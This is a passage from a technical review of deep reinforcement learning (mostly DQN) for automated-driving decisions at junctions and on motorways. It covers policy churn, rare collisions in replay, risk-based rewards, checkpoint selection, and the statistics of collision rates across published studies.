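Retraining a network from scratch can change its decisions more than one further update does. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) measured how often Q-networks trained with different random seeds chose the same action on recorded expert play of two Atari games. Agreement was low, partly because action gaps were small. Rounding the Q-values to a fixed grid raised agreement because it turns near-ties into exact ties, which a fixed rule can settle the same way every time. But on Breakout, rounding alone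 made the networks agree on wrong actions. Adding regularisation, which discourages large weights, restored the game score and kept the higher agreement.

A designer might round the values and break ties in favour of braking. This would make the truck brake early as it approaches the stationary car, but it could also keep the truck waiting forever at an empty junction. When the reward for crossing is 10, waiting a tenth of a second lowers the value by at most 0.05. Rounding coarse enough to remove harmless differences would remove this one too, so waiting and crossing could tie at every step and the truck would keep braking.

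*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) points out that differences between training runs make safety validation unreliable. If a developer changes the reward, retrains the agent and sees fewer collisions, the drop may be due to variation between runs and not the new reward. The paper's method, QED, trains two value networks together and makes the policy more random wherever the two disagree. On 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the differences between runs by up to a factor of 100 and roughly halved the variance in returns, but modestly increased training time.

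QED relies on policies that assign a probability to every action, so it does not carry over to ordinary DQN. It also achieves some of its consistency by making every run behave more randomly. This kind of consistency does not make trucks safe, because they still choose their actions partly at random in front of a junction.

### Reducing churn during training

The test that widened the action gaps used an existing method called advantage learning, which reduced churn without ruining exploration. Because it directly widens the small gaps, it is a natural candidate for agents that decide many times a second. However, these are gaps between the network's own estimates, and widening them does not identify which action is actually best.

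Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, describe how churn can feed on itself. An update for one batch changes the values of states outside it, which changes their greedy actions, which in turn biases later updates. Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch from the replay buffer and adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ × the average of (Q_new(s, a) − Q_old(s, a))² over the second batch

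Q_old comes from the network one update earlier, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With double DQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, CHAIN reduced the changes in greedy actions and improved scores over six seeds. It needs only a few extra lines of code. But the second batch comes from the same buffer as the first, so the penalty does little to limit value changes in states that are rare in the buffer. If λ is too high, the penalty could also slow a correction the agent needs, such as lowering the value of pulling out when that action has led to a crash.

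*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) delays each change of policy until the value estimates have settled. In a small grid world with four rooms, the policy-learning method PPO acted on early, inaccurate estimates. It then stopped visiting some areas and never gathered the data that would have corrected the errors. The delayed method kept visiting those areas and found the best policy. A driving agent that gives up a manoeuvre too early could miss corrective data in the same way, but a grid world provides little evidence of how much the delay would help in traffic.

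### Rare collisions in the replay buffer

None of these methods gives the network more examples of danger. If one transition in 10,000 is a collision, a buffer of 500,000 transitions holds about 50 collisions, and only about one in 310 random batches of 32 contains any.

As the agent improves, collisions become even rarer. The truck trained with plain DQN collided in 10.7% of crossings, which took about 16 steps each, or roughly once in 150 steps. At that rate, about one batch in 5 would contain a collision. With the cautious quantile network, collisions occurred in 0.1% of crossings, which took 24 steps each. About one batch in 750 would then contain a collision, not counting those caused by random exploration. This may be one reason an agent gets worse at recognizing danger late in training.

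If the car makes ten decisions a second, the mistake at the last safe moment comes about four seconds, or 40 decisions, before the impact. Each refresh of the target network carries the effect of the collision back by one decision, so the value estimates at that moment change only after about 40 refreshes, or 800,000 training steps. By then the original record of the collision has long since left the replay buffer. With one decision a second, the effect reaches the same moment in only about four refreshes.

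Prioritised replay makes better use of the few collisions available. If the program draws each collision record 100 times as often as an ordinary one, a collision appears in roughly every fourth batch instead of every 310th. However, strong prioritisation can make training less stable, as the Atari experiments on divergence showed. The method also selects records by prediction error rather than by danger. At first the error is large only at the moment of impact. The decision at the last safe moment does not stand out until bootstrapping has passed the collision penalty back to it.

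### Penalising risk before a collision

A denser reward avoids this delay by penalising the agent as soon as it gives up its last way out. Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a reward in CARLA. Twice a second, a DQN agent chose whether to stop, drive slowly at 1 metre per second or drive fast at 5. Its reward for each step was

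0.8 × R_risk + 0.2 × v/5

where v is its speed. To find R_risk, the program makes worst-case assumptions about every relevant vehicle and runs two checks: whether the agent's car could still stop before the paths cross, and whether it could get clear before the other vehicle arrives. Each check gives a score between −1 for unsafe and 0 for safe with a good margin. One way out is enough, so the program keeps the better score for each vehicle. R_risk is then the worst of those scores across all vehicles.

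For the second check, a time gap of 3 seconds or more scores 0 and one below 0.1 seconds scores −1, with scores in between following a curve. A car that can no longer stop in time still receives a reward of 0.2 per step at full speed, and the risk penalty cancels this out at a time gap of about 1.55 seconds. The designer can see how much risk the reward allows at each step, and the agent receives the penalty immediately.

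Kamran and colleagues compared this agent with a collision-only agent, which received a reward of 1 for crossing, −2 for a collision and a tiny penalty for each step. Both used double DQN and prioritised replay, and both reached high success rates. Even with prioritised replay, the collision-only agent improved less steadily, which Kamran and colleagues attribute mainly to its sparse rewards. It also tended to drive fast towards the hidden road and stop suddenly, whereas the other agent slowed down.

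The risk-based agent also succeeded more often in tests with denser traffic, worse visibility, noisy speed measurements or a sensor range of 40 metres instead of the 70 used in training. At 40 metres, a rule-based driver using the same safety checks failed because stopping was the only action it could guarantee to be safe, while the risk-based agent got across by accepting some risk.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from more frequent feedback, because the two rewards also favour different driving. With the collision-only reward and a discount factor of 0.99 per half-second step, the break-even formula implies that saving ten seconds is worth a collision risk of up to about 6%. Some of that agent's risk-taking may therefore have been correct for its reward. Comparing the two agents again, with the collision-only agent's penalty raised until slow driving gives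 the higher return, would separate the effects.

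## Comparing algorithms and choosing which trained network to keep

The final network from a training run is often not the best one the run produced. Its performance depends partly on when training happens to stop, because of policy churn. It also depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and every later random choice. Someone who trains one network, keeps the final version and counts its crashes cannot tell how much of the result is due to the algorithm.

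A fairer comparison goes like this:

1. Give every algorithm the same reward, inputs, actions and traffic, and tune each with similar care.
2. Train each one with several random seeds.
3. Save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
4. Run every checkpoint on a fixed set of validation situations and keep the best one from each seed.
5. Run the kept networks once on a separate and larger set of test situations.
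6. Report collisions, unfinished trips and reward for each seed.

The validation and test situations have to differ because the best validation score is partly luck. Suppose a run saves 40 checkpoints, all with a true collision rate of 3% per episode, and each drives 100 validation episodes. Each checkpoint has a 4.8% chance of finishing without a collision, but the chance that at least one of the 40 does is about 86%. The developer would then keep a network with a perfect validation record, even though its true collision rate is 3%.

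The same problem arises with language models. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that evaluating a checkpoint on the examples used to choose it can overstate its benefit.

### Four methods at one intersection

Xie and Liu followed most of this procedure in the clearest comparison of DQN with other methods on a driving task. The car has to cross an intersection within 20 seconds while four other vehicles drive straight on at constant speed. The four layouts differ in how many of those vehicles cross the car's path, from one to all four. They trained each network on all four layouts.

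DQN competed with three other methods:

- **Fitted value iteration** learns the value of each state instead of each action. To form a target, it uses an exact model of the traffic to work out where each of the nine accelerations would lead, then takes the best result. It needs the model again for every decision on the road.
- **Rollout classification policy iteration**, or rollout policy iteration for short, learns a policy. From a given state, it simulates all nine accelerations, follows its current policy to the end of each episode and adds up the rewards. It then trains the network to pick the acceleration with the highest total.
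- **Discrete DDPG** is an actor-critic method adapted to a fixed list of actions. Like DQN, it learns from experience without a model.

Every method used five seeds, 2.5 million network updates and networks of the same basic size. For each seed, Xie and Liu kept the checkpoint with the highest average reward on 500 starting states and tested it on 4,000 others, giving 20,000 test runs per method. The table converts their percentages into collision counts out of 5,000 runs per layout. The last column shows how far each method's average reward fell short of the reference planner's.

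| Method | 1 crossing vehicle | 2 | 3 | 4 | All runs | Reward shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Fitted value iteration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 20 | 20.98 |
| Discrete DDPG | 0 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 26 | 9.92 |
| DQN | 0 | 8 | 18 | 53 | 79 | 18.40 |

These crashes are failures of learning, because the optimiser used as the reference planner never collided and the reward did not favour crashing. An agent loses about 385 points in even the mildest collision, more than the roughly 330 it would lose in speed penalties by standing still for the full 20 seconds. It could otherwise gain by ending an episode early, because the reward consists only of penalties, for driving at the wrong speed and for being close to other vehicles.

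Xie and Liu attribute the success of rollout policy iteration to its targets. The traffic is deterministic, so one simulated run gives the exact total reward of an action, whereas the other three methods bootstrap. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not separate the effect of exact targets from two other advantages of rollout policy iteration. The method had an exact model, which nobody has for real traffic, and it used about 237 times as much data as DQN to compute its targets.

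Fitted value iteration also bootstraps, but it had about a quarter as many collisions as DQN. One possible reason is that its model provides the result of all nine accelerations in every state it trains on. DQN trains only on the result of the acceleration it took, so its value estimates may be poor for an emergency manoeuvre that it rarely tries.

Ranking the methods by reward would have hidden differences in how often they crashed. DQN had a smaller reward shortfall than fitted value iteration but nearly four times as many collisions. Xie and Liu explain that collisions are too rare to affect the average reward much. The reward also subtracts between 385 and 10,000 points for a collision, depending on how close the two vehicles' centres are at that moment, so two agents with the same number of collisions can have quite different average rewards.

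The simulation treats each vehicle as a point and records a collision only when two points come within half a metre. Real cars are wider than that and would touch sooner. The collision counts are useful for comparing the four methods, but the 0.4% collision rate is not an estimate of how often a real car would crash at such a junction.

### Stable training and safe driving

Xie and Liu also measured how much each method deteriorated after its best checkpoint. The drop is the difference between the best average reward and the average over the last ten checkpoints, divided by the absolute value of the reference planner's average reward. "Data" is the number of times the program uses a record to compute a target. The ± figures are standard deviations over the five seeds.

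| Method | Drop | Data used by the best checkpoint | Data used in total | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout policy iteration | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 36.2 ± 1.1 billion | 37.9 billion | 0.051 ± 0.003 ms |
| Fitted value iteration | 0.356 ± 0.169 | 446 ± 153 million | 1.44 billion | 0.227 ± 0.007 ms |
| DQN | 0.105 ± 0.011 | 154 ± 4 million | 160 million | 0.048 ± 0.003 ms |
| Discrete DDPG | 0.946 ± 0.496 | 55 ± 17 million | 160 million | 0.050 ± 0.003 ms |
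| Reference planner | – | – | – | 370 ± 9 s |

DQN was the more stable of the two model-free methods, but it crashed three times as often as the other. Its reward was still rising slowly near the end of training, and its best checkpoint came 96% of the way through on average. Longer training might therefore have reduced its collisions.

Discrete DDPG reached its best checkpoint after about a third of the training and then got much worse. Xie and Liu counted collisions only for the selected checkpoints, so its 26 collisions came from that early stage. A developer who kept the final network instead would have had much lower average reward and probably more collisions. With DQN, the developer would have lost far less reward by keeping the final network.

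### What to select on

Many developers don't deliberately choose which trained network to keep. Echevarrieta and colleagues point out that the popular library Stable Baselines3 returns the last network by default. Two other libraries, Sample Factory and RL Games, keep the network with the best average performance over recent training episodes. This needs no extra simulation, but those episodes may come from several successive versions of the policy, so the average doesn't measure any single version.

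Separate validation episodes avoid this mixing but take time that could have gone into training. Echevarrieta and colleagues account for this in their measure of accuracy by comparing the network chosen by validation with the best one the run would have reached if it had spent that time on further training. After experiments with 30 seeds per task, they still recommend validation, with a limit on how much time it takes.

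For driving, the validation score also needs to reflect crashes. *For SALE* (2023) judges a checkpoint by its worst result over a few episodes instead of its average, and stops the assessment early if a result falls below the saved checkpoint's worst. This suits an agent that fails often, but a driving agent that crashes in 0.4% of runs has a 96% chance of completing ten without a collision, so its worst result would usually not reveal the crash risk.

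Even 500 validation states are few for comparing checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint collides in 0.4% of states and another in 0.8%, or two and four collisions on average. If their failures are independent, the worse checkpoint will collide no more often than the better one in about 27% of such comparisons.

Validating in harder situations makes dangerous checkpoints easier to detect. Two-thirds of DQN's collisions in the intersection study happened in the layout with four crossing vehicles, where its collision rate was 1.06%. With 500 validation states from that layout alone, a checkpoint twice as dangerous would go undetected only about 11% of the time. The developer would still need the other layouts to check that the car drives acceptably in easier traffic.

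A developer who trains five networks with different random seeds but needs only one can keep the network with the best validation result. Judging the algorithm requires all five results, because the next training run may turn out like any of them.

### What a low collision count proves

If an agent's true collision rate per episode is p and the episodes are independent, the probability that it completes 100 test episodes without a collision is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is 37% when p is 1% and about 5% when p is 3%. Completing 100 episodes without a collision therefore rules out collision rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1%.

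For n episodes, the upper limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After a thousand independent episodes without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on an agent's collision rate is about 0.3% per episode. After ten thousand, it is about 0.03%. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take about three million such episodes, and more if the agent crashed even once.

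When there are plenty of collisions, a simple formula gives an interval around the measured rate. DQN's 79 collisions in 20,000 runs are a rate of 0.395%. If all the runs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.00395 × 0.99605 / 20,000) = 0.044%

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.31% to 0.48%.

This formula fails for very small counts. It would give a negative lower limit for rollout policy iteration, which had one collision. The exact method instead sets the upper limit at the highest rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of one collision or fewer, and the lower limit at the lowest rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of one or more. The resulting interval runs from 0.0001% to 0.028%.

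With either method, the difference between DQN and the other three algorithms is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of test states. But chance alone would often produce a difference as large as that between fitted value iteration, with 20 collisions, and discrete DDPG, with 26.

### Five networks, the same 4,000 situations

The 20,000 runs were not independent, however, because Xie and Liu tested all five networks of each method on the same 4,000 starting states. If one network fails from a starting state because it is hard, the others may well fail from it too.

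The effect depends on ρ, the correlation between two networks' collisions in the same state. With five networks, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + 4ρ)

If ρ is 0, the standard error does not change. If ρ is 1, the networks all fail in the same states, and the 79 collisions represent only about 16 different situations out of 4,000. The standard error is then 2.2 times as large, and the interval for DQN widens to between 0.20% and 0.59%. The true value of ρ is probably between 0 and 1, and it could be calculated from a list of the states in which each network collided.

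DQN's lack of collisions in 5,000 runs of the easiest layout is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is 0.06%. If the five networks behave alike, there are only 1,000 independent situations, and the limit is 0.3%.

Sharing the states does remove the risk that one method was given easier traffic, so differences between methods are more reliable.

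These intervals describe how the five existing networks would do in more situations of the same kind, but not how a sixth network would do. For a sixth network, the sample is the five training runs, so the total of 79 collisions is not enough, and the result also depends on how they were spread among the runs. With invented counts of 12, 14, 16, 17 and 20, the usual formula for five measurements would give an average rate between 0.30% and 0.49%. With invented counts of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 60, the interval would stretch from zero to about 1.2%, and it would make sense to find out what went wrong in the run with 60 collisions.

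### DQN against other methods elsewhere

Other driving studies rank DQN anywhere from worst to best on collisions, and most of their comparisons are harder to interpret.

*A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (Gao, Qu and Chen, 2025) reports the largest apparent disadvantage for DQN. In dense traffic in CARLA, DQN collided in 53.3% of runs, compared with 10.5% for the paper's version of PPO. But the PPO agent also received an overhead image and predictions of where nearby cars were going. Without these inputs, PPO collided in 50.0% of runs, so nearly all of the improvement came from the extra inputs rather than from PPO.

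PPO also did better in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*. PPO joined the platoon successfully in more than 97.5% of attempts and collided in under 1% at every traffic level. DQN and double DQN succeeded less than 90% of the time when the platoon lane was busiest, mostly because they joined in the wrong place or not at all. Without an extra penalty for short times to collision, these failures largely disappeared but collisions increased.

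The loss function may have contributed to PPO's advantage over the two DQN agents. The penalty for a collision was 10,000 points, but both DQN agents were trained with a smooth L1 loss, which, like the Huber loss, can cancel much of the effect of such a large penalty. Repeating the comparison with a smaller penalty would show whether the advantage depends on this.

DQN looks better in a comparison by Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*. They trained four seeds of each method in six simulated scenarios and found the following crash rates:

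| Scenario | DQN crash rate | PPO crash rate | DQN return | PPO return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0% | 8% | 78 | 141 |
| Right turn | 30% | 10% | 74 | 111 |
| Roundabout | 4% | 18% | 42 | 118 |
| Highway driving | 20% | 20% | 14 | 144 |
| Highway merge | 0% | 2% | 4 | 45 |
| Highway split | 0% | 6% | 40 | 148 |

DQN crashed less than PPO in four scenarios, but its returns suggest that it did so without reliably reaching its destination. On the highway merge, it never crashed, yet its average return was only 4. Reaching the destination earns 100 points and a wrong turn loses 100, so DQN either hardly ever arrived or made enough wrong turns to cancel out its arrivals.

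Schmidt and colleagues' SafeDQN trains a second network to estimate crash risk. It combines this estimate with the ordinary Q-value, using a weight that rises while crashes exceed a set limit. SafeDQN had no crashes in five scenarios and an 18% crash rate in highway driving. But its average return on the merge was only 5, so it had much the same problem there as DQN.

Because value-based agents often got worse late in training, Schmidt and colleagues selected a checkpoint from each run instead of reporting the final network. They kept roughly the tenth of checkpoints with the lowest crash rates, then reported the one with the highest return among them. This is a reasonable way to put safety first, but the reported crash rates come from the same 100-episode evaluations used to select the checkpoints, so some of the rates reported as zero are probably higher in reality.

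Newer variants of DQN don't reliably improve on the original. *Prediction Based Decision Making for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yildirim, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2022) tested five variants in recorded motorway traffic. Plain DQN averaged 12.73 collisions per test, double DQN 13.11 and dueling DQN 13.82. The best variant, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights, averaged 11.55.

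Each variant was tested 45 times. If collisions happen independently, each average has a standard error of about 0.5, so plain and double DQN are indistinguishable. The gap between the best and worst variants is about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance in testing but could still come from differences between training runs. Giving plain DQN predictions of other drivers' lane changes reduced its average only to 12.44. Giving it perfect knowledge of those lane changes, which no real car has, reduced the average to 10.84.

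The length of training can matter more than any of these choices. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained DQN for 20,000 and 50,000 steps and tested each network in 100 highway episodes. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 37% (exact confidence interval 28% to 47%) to 11% (6% to 19%), so the network trained for longer was safer on this highway. However, both results come from a single random seed, and another seed could show a smaller improvement or none. The network trained for longer also drove more slowly, averaging 26.8 metres per second instead of 28.3, and changed lanes half as often.

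If the comparison had stopped at 20,000 steps, DQN could have looked far worse than a method that learns faster. Anyone comparing algorithms should therefore check whether each one is still improving when training ends.

### Avoiding collisions by not moving

A car can avoid most collisions by never entering the junction. *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (Cao and Yun, 2022) measures this by counting the episodes that end in collision, success or "freezing", where the car has neither crashed nor arrived after 13 seconds.

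DQN and two actor-critic methods, A2C and PPO, were each trained five times, and each method was tested in 10,000 episodes per scenario. The last column of the table gives collisions as a share of all episodes except frozen ones.

| Scenario and method | Collision | Success | Freezing | Collisions among unfrozen episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, DQN | 56.9% | 29.2% | 13.9% | 66% |
| Intersection, A2C | 65.5% | 34.5% | 0% | 66% |
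| Intersection, PPO | 64.5% | 35.5% | 0% | 64% |
| Roundabout, DQN | 14.7% | 34.0% | 51.3% | 30% |
| Roundabout, A2C | 7.2% | 46.4% | 46.5% | 13% |
| Roundabout, PPO | 20.5% | 74.4% | 5.1% | 22% |

At the intersection, DQN had the lowest collision rate and also the lowest success rate. Its advantage in collision rate disappears when the episodes in which it froze are left out. At the roundabout, it froze in more than half of the episodes. In one example, it stayed at the entrance when entering seemed safe and started moving only when the roundabout was empty, shortly before time ran out.

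Freezing is sometimes the right decision, because other cars in this simulator can crash into each other and block the road ahead. Cao and Yun suspect that such crashes explain some of the freezing by an improved DQN, which uses an attention mechanism to focus on the most relevant vehicles. At the intersection, that agent reduced the collision rate to 14.6% and raised the success rate to 52.6%, but it froze in 32.9% of episodes. At the roundabout, it froze in only 3.3% of episodes and succeeded in 83.9%.

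The standard deviations in this study, measured between batches of 100 episodes, also show how much the training runs differed. For DQN at the intersection, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 5.0 percentage points. The measured value was 5.4, so the five networks had similar collision rates. At the roundabout, chance would give 3.5 points but the measured value was 7.2, so the collision rates of the networks themselves must have had a standard deviation of around 6 points. With only five networks, the average of 14.7% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, whereas treating the 10,000 episodes as independent would give 0.35.

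Slow driving can have the same effect as freezing. Anvar and colleagues also let a small language model, Gemma3-12B, drive without any reinforcement learning. It avoided collisions in 94% of episodes on one highway, compared with 79% for the longer-trained DQN, by driving at about 20.5 metres per second on average and never changing lanes. In this simulator, faster traffic pulls away and leaves a slow car with little to hit. On a real motorway, a car driving much more slowly than the rest endangers the vehicles behind it.

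### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to average DQN's collision rate over all these studies, but the published figures measure different things.

| Study | DQN's figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and Liu | 0.40% | Runs in which two points came within 0.5 m |
| Cao and Yun | 56.9% and 14.7% | Episodes of up to 13 s that ended in a collision |
| Gao and colleagues | 53.3% | Runs through dense, slow traffic that ended in a collision |
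| Yildirim and colleagues | 12.73 | Average number of collisions per test |

Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Policies*, use another measure, the share of each episode with a collision error, so one long scrape along a barrier can count for more than several brief impacts. They ranked DQN second of four discrete-action methods, behind the actor-critic method A3C, although DQN's replay buffer had a listed size of only 400, compared with 500,000 records for the truck at the crossroads.

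The unit of a reported collision rate is sometimes unclear. *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives DQN the highest collision rate of five methods, at 0.065 "per 100 episodes". Taken literally, this is one collision in about 1,500 episodes. If it is a fraction averaged over batches of 100 episodes, the rate is 6.5%, a hundred times higher.

The studies also differ in their traffic and rewards. Yildirim and colleagues used motorway recordings in which the other cars cannot react to the agent, so some drive into it whatever it does. In Cao and Yun's study, the surrounding cars brake when they predict a collision and it is their turn to give way. Cao and Yun subtracted only 1 point for a collision at the roundabout, while driving at top speed earned 0.5, so some of those crashes may have been worthwhile under that reward.

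A pooled rate would mostly reflect which tasks researchers chose. Even within one study, the rate depends on the mix of tasks. Xie and Liu tested equal numbers of states from their four layouts, and DQN's rate of 0.40% is the average across them. The same five networks would have had a rate of 0% if every test had involved one crossing vehicle, and 1.06% with four.

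## Testing beyond the training conditions

Most of the collision rates so far come from tests in the same kind of traffic the agent was trained in. On a real road, a car will eventually encounter something new, such as a wider junction, a parked van or a driver unlike any in the simulator. Developers can prepare for this by testing a trained agent in new situations and counting its failures, or by running a program that searches for situations in which it fails.

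### Five junctions and a cautious rule

Isele and colleagues tested their DQN agents on five manoeuvres at junctions without traffic lights. The car started from rest and had 20 seconds to finish. For comparison, they ran the rule from their own automated car. It estimates how long each approaching car, at its present speed, will take to arrive, and lets the automated car pull out only if this time to collision is above a threshold. The table gives results from 10,000 trials per scenario. The car never collided when it followed the rule.

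| Scenario | Rule: reached goal | Wait-or-go DQN: reached goal | Wait-or-go DQN: collided | Speed-control DQN: reached goal | Speed-control DQN: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 99.61% | 99.96% | 0.04% | 99.5% | 0.47% |
| Left turn | 99.7% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Left turn across two lanes | 99.42% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.79% | 0.11% |
| Straight across | 99.91% | 99.78% | 0.01% | 99.76% | 0.14% |
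| Across six lanes, heavier traffic | 39.2% | 98.46% | 0.84% | 82.97% | 1.37% |

The rule had no collisions partly because the researchers tuned it, choosing the lowest threshold in each scenario that gave none. In three scenarios the wait-or-go agent collided once in 10,000 trials, which is no real evidence that it was less safe than the rule. It collided 84 times on the six-lane road, which is a clear difference, but the rule reached the goal there in only 39% of trials, not much better than the 30% for choosing actions at random.

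The rule did so badly because it makes the car wait until every other car has cleared its path, and it requires the same margin for cars in distant lanes as for those in the nearest one. The DQN agent left while cars were still crossing because it had learned that they would be gone by the time it arrived. It also learned to pull out just behind a passing car, which saves time but can confuse other drivers.

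Lowering the rule's threshold shortened crossing times but caused collisions. At equal crossing times, DQN had fewer collisions than the rule in every scenario. The rule's practical advantage is that an engineer can make it more cautious by changing one number. Making the DQN agent more cautious would require changing its reward and retraining it, with no guarantee of eliminating collisions.

These low collision rates also depended on the other drivers, who could brake for the car. Isele and colleagues observed that the agent could anticipate whether an oncoming car had time to brake. An agent that relies on other drivers braking will do worse when they are not paying attention.

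### What each set of actions could not do

In a second experiment, other cars never slowed down and obstacles hid part of the road. The task was a left turn across two lanes, with twice the traffic density and a 60-second limit. Isele and colleagues switched to a dueling network with prioritised replay, and changed the rule so that the car could creep forward to see. Each cell shows the share of trials that ended in a collision, then the share that ran out of time.

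| Obstacle length | Wait or go | Wait, creep or go | Speed control | Rule with creeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 29.2% / 0.1% | 7.1% / 0.1% | 7.3% / 0.1% | 0% / 15.9% |
| 60 m | 36.65% / 6.2% | 7.1% / 0% | 11.05% / 0.1% | 0% / 16.9% |
| 90 m | 27.9% / 45.8% | 3.7% / 0% | 13.8% / 0% | 0% / 12.4% |

The wait-or-go agent could not move to a place with a better view. Its collision rate fell with the longest obstacle, but only because it so often waited until the trial timed out. Among trials that did not time out, its collision rate rose from 29% to 39% and then 51% as the obstacle grew. The break-even collision risk under this reward is about 36%, so the best available choice may have been to pull out blind past a 30-metre obstacle and to wait behind a 90-metre one.

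The creeping agent could edge forward and look, but once it chose "go" it could no longer brake for a car that appeared late. The speed-control agent could both creep and stop halfway across to let someone pass. It reached the point of full visibility fastest, but with the two longer obstacles it collided more often than the creeping agent. Isele and colleagues attribute the creeping agent's higher success rate to having fewer actions to choose from.

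The rule with creeping again had no collisions, but its successful crossings took about 29 seconds, compared with 12 to 16 for the creeping agent. A developer choosing one of these controllers for use on a road would have good reason to choose the rule.

### Moving a policy to another junction

To test how well a policy transfers to other manoeuvres, Isele and colleagues trained wait-or-go agents on one manoeuvre and ran them on the others without further training. They used only 25,000 simulated training runs, a tenth of the usual number, to keep the agents from fitting one scenario too closely. The table shows success rates.

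| Tested on | Trained on right turn | Trained on left turn | Trained on two-lane left turn | Trained on straight across | Trained on six lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 99.0% | 98.5% | 81.1% | 98.1% | 74.1% |
| Left turn | 87.7% | 96.3% | 76.8% | 95.1% | 66.2% |
| Two-lane left turn | 70.1% | 76.3% | 91.7% | 74.5% | 74.6% |
| Straight across | 87.2% | 97.2% | 79.0% | 97.6% | 69.9% |
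| Six lanes | 58.7% | 60.7% | 72.3% | 62.4% | 78.5% |

Changing the number of lanes reduced success more than changing the manoeuvre. An agent trained on the single-lane left turn succeeded in 97.2% of straight crossings but only 76.3% of left turns across two lanes. Isele and colleagues think this is mostly because the input represents the road as a grid of cells seen from above. An agent that has only crossed one lane has had little need to learn how to respond to cars in more distant cells.

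Training on the hardest scenario, the six-lane road, did not prepare the agent well for the easier ones. Averaged over all five tests, this agent had the lowest success rate, about 73%, compared with 86% for the agent trained on the left turn. It may have needed more training, since its success rate was only 78.5% even on the six-lane road.

These figures combine collisions and time-outs, so they do not show whether an agent failed by waiting too long or by driving into a gap that closed.

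### An agent that had never met another car

In *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020) warned that a vehicle trained with DQN or double DQN might learn an unstable, sub-optimal policy that often fails, including by colliding. They reasoned that these algorithms overestimate Q-values and learn unstably, and that they cannot distinguish desirable states from undesirable ones. They proposed dueling double DQN as a solution.

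Other research supports the first reason, but the second is weak because an ordinary DQN already gives each state a value, its highest Q-value. Gupta and colleagues never trained a DQN or double DQN agent to compare with theirs, so their warning is a hypothesis that their experiment does not test. Yildirim and colleagues compared the variants in recorded motorway traffic and found no advantage for dueling DQN.

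The experiment is much more informative about distribution shift, a difference between training and test situations. It used a 1.4-kilometre route in CARLA. The agent received images from a forward camera and chose among nine combinations of steering and speed changes. A baseline agent learned the route with no other vehicles on it. Gupta and colleagues then made two copies of its network. One kept learning to drive the route, while the other controlled an oncoming car and earned reward for hitting the first copy's car. The researchers tested the baseline and two versions of the driver trained this way, each in 100 trials per scenario.

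| Test | Baseline | After 243,000 episodes with the hostile car | After 353,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, whole route | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 moving cars in the town, 95% of route | 23% | 49% | 61% |
| 5 parked cars on the route, 95% of route | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| Hit by the hostile car | 22% | 34% | 28% |

The baseline was a dueling double DQN with prioritised replay, a design that was supposed to be more reliable. It drove the empty road perfectly, but it completed 95% of the route in only 23 of 100 trials among moving cars and in four among parked cars. The algorithm was the same in all these tests. The agent had learned to follow a road, but it had never had a reason to learn to avoid cars in the image.

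Training against the hostile car helped, and the improvement from 23% to 61% is far too large to be chance in 100 trials. The improvement carried over to parked cars, which neither version had met in training. For the longer-trained version, the average force of collisions also fell, by 66% among moving cars and 28% among parked ones. That version still failed about once every 2.7 kilometres among moving cars, assuming a constant failure rate along the route. Some of those failures were rear-end collisions that no agent with only a forward camera could have avoided.

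It is less clear that the other car's hostility caused the improvement. The improved drivers had trained for hundreds of thousands more episodes with another car present, and the baseline had not. A third agent, trained for just as long with a car that drove normally, would have shown how much of the gain came from encountering any other car. Testing the original warning would require training DQN, double DQN and the dueling version in the same traffic, with several random seeds each.

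The hostile car also hit the improved drivers more often than the baseline. Gupta and colleagues explain that it had learned to attack those drivers in particular. With 100 trials each, the differences could be partly due to chance, but they suggest that an agent can improve in ordinary traffic without getting better at avoiding collisions with a car that has learned to attack it.

### Which simulated drivers to train with

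If an agent will meet human drivers, it seems natural to train it with the most realistic simulated ones. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested this assumption on a simulated three-lane motorway. They built eight models of human drivers:

- three sets of traditional traffic rules, with some settings fitted to recordings of German motorways
- three neural networks that learned to imitate the same recordings
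- two models that accelerated and steered at random

Researchers trained a DQN agent among drivers of each of eight types, with three random seeds, and tested every agent with all eight types. For the tests, they refitted the driver models to separate recordings, so an agent never faced exactly the drivers it had trained with.

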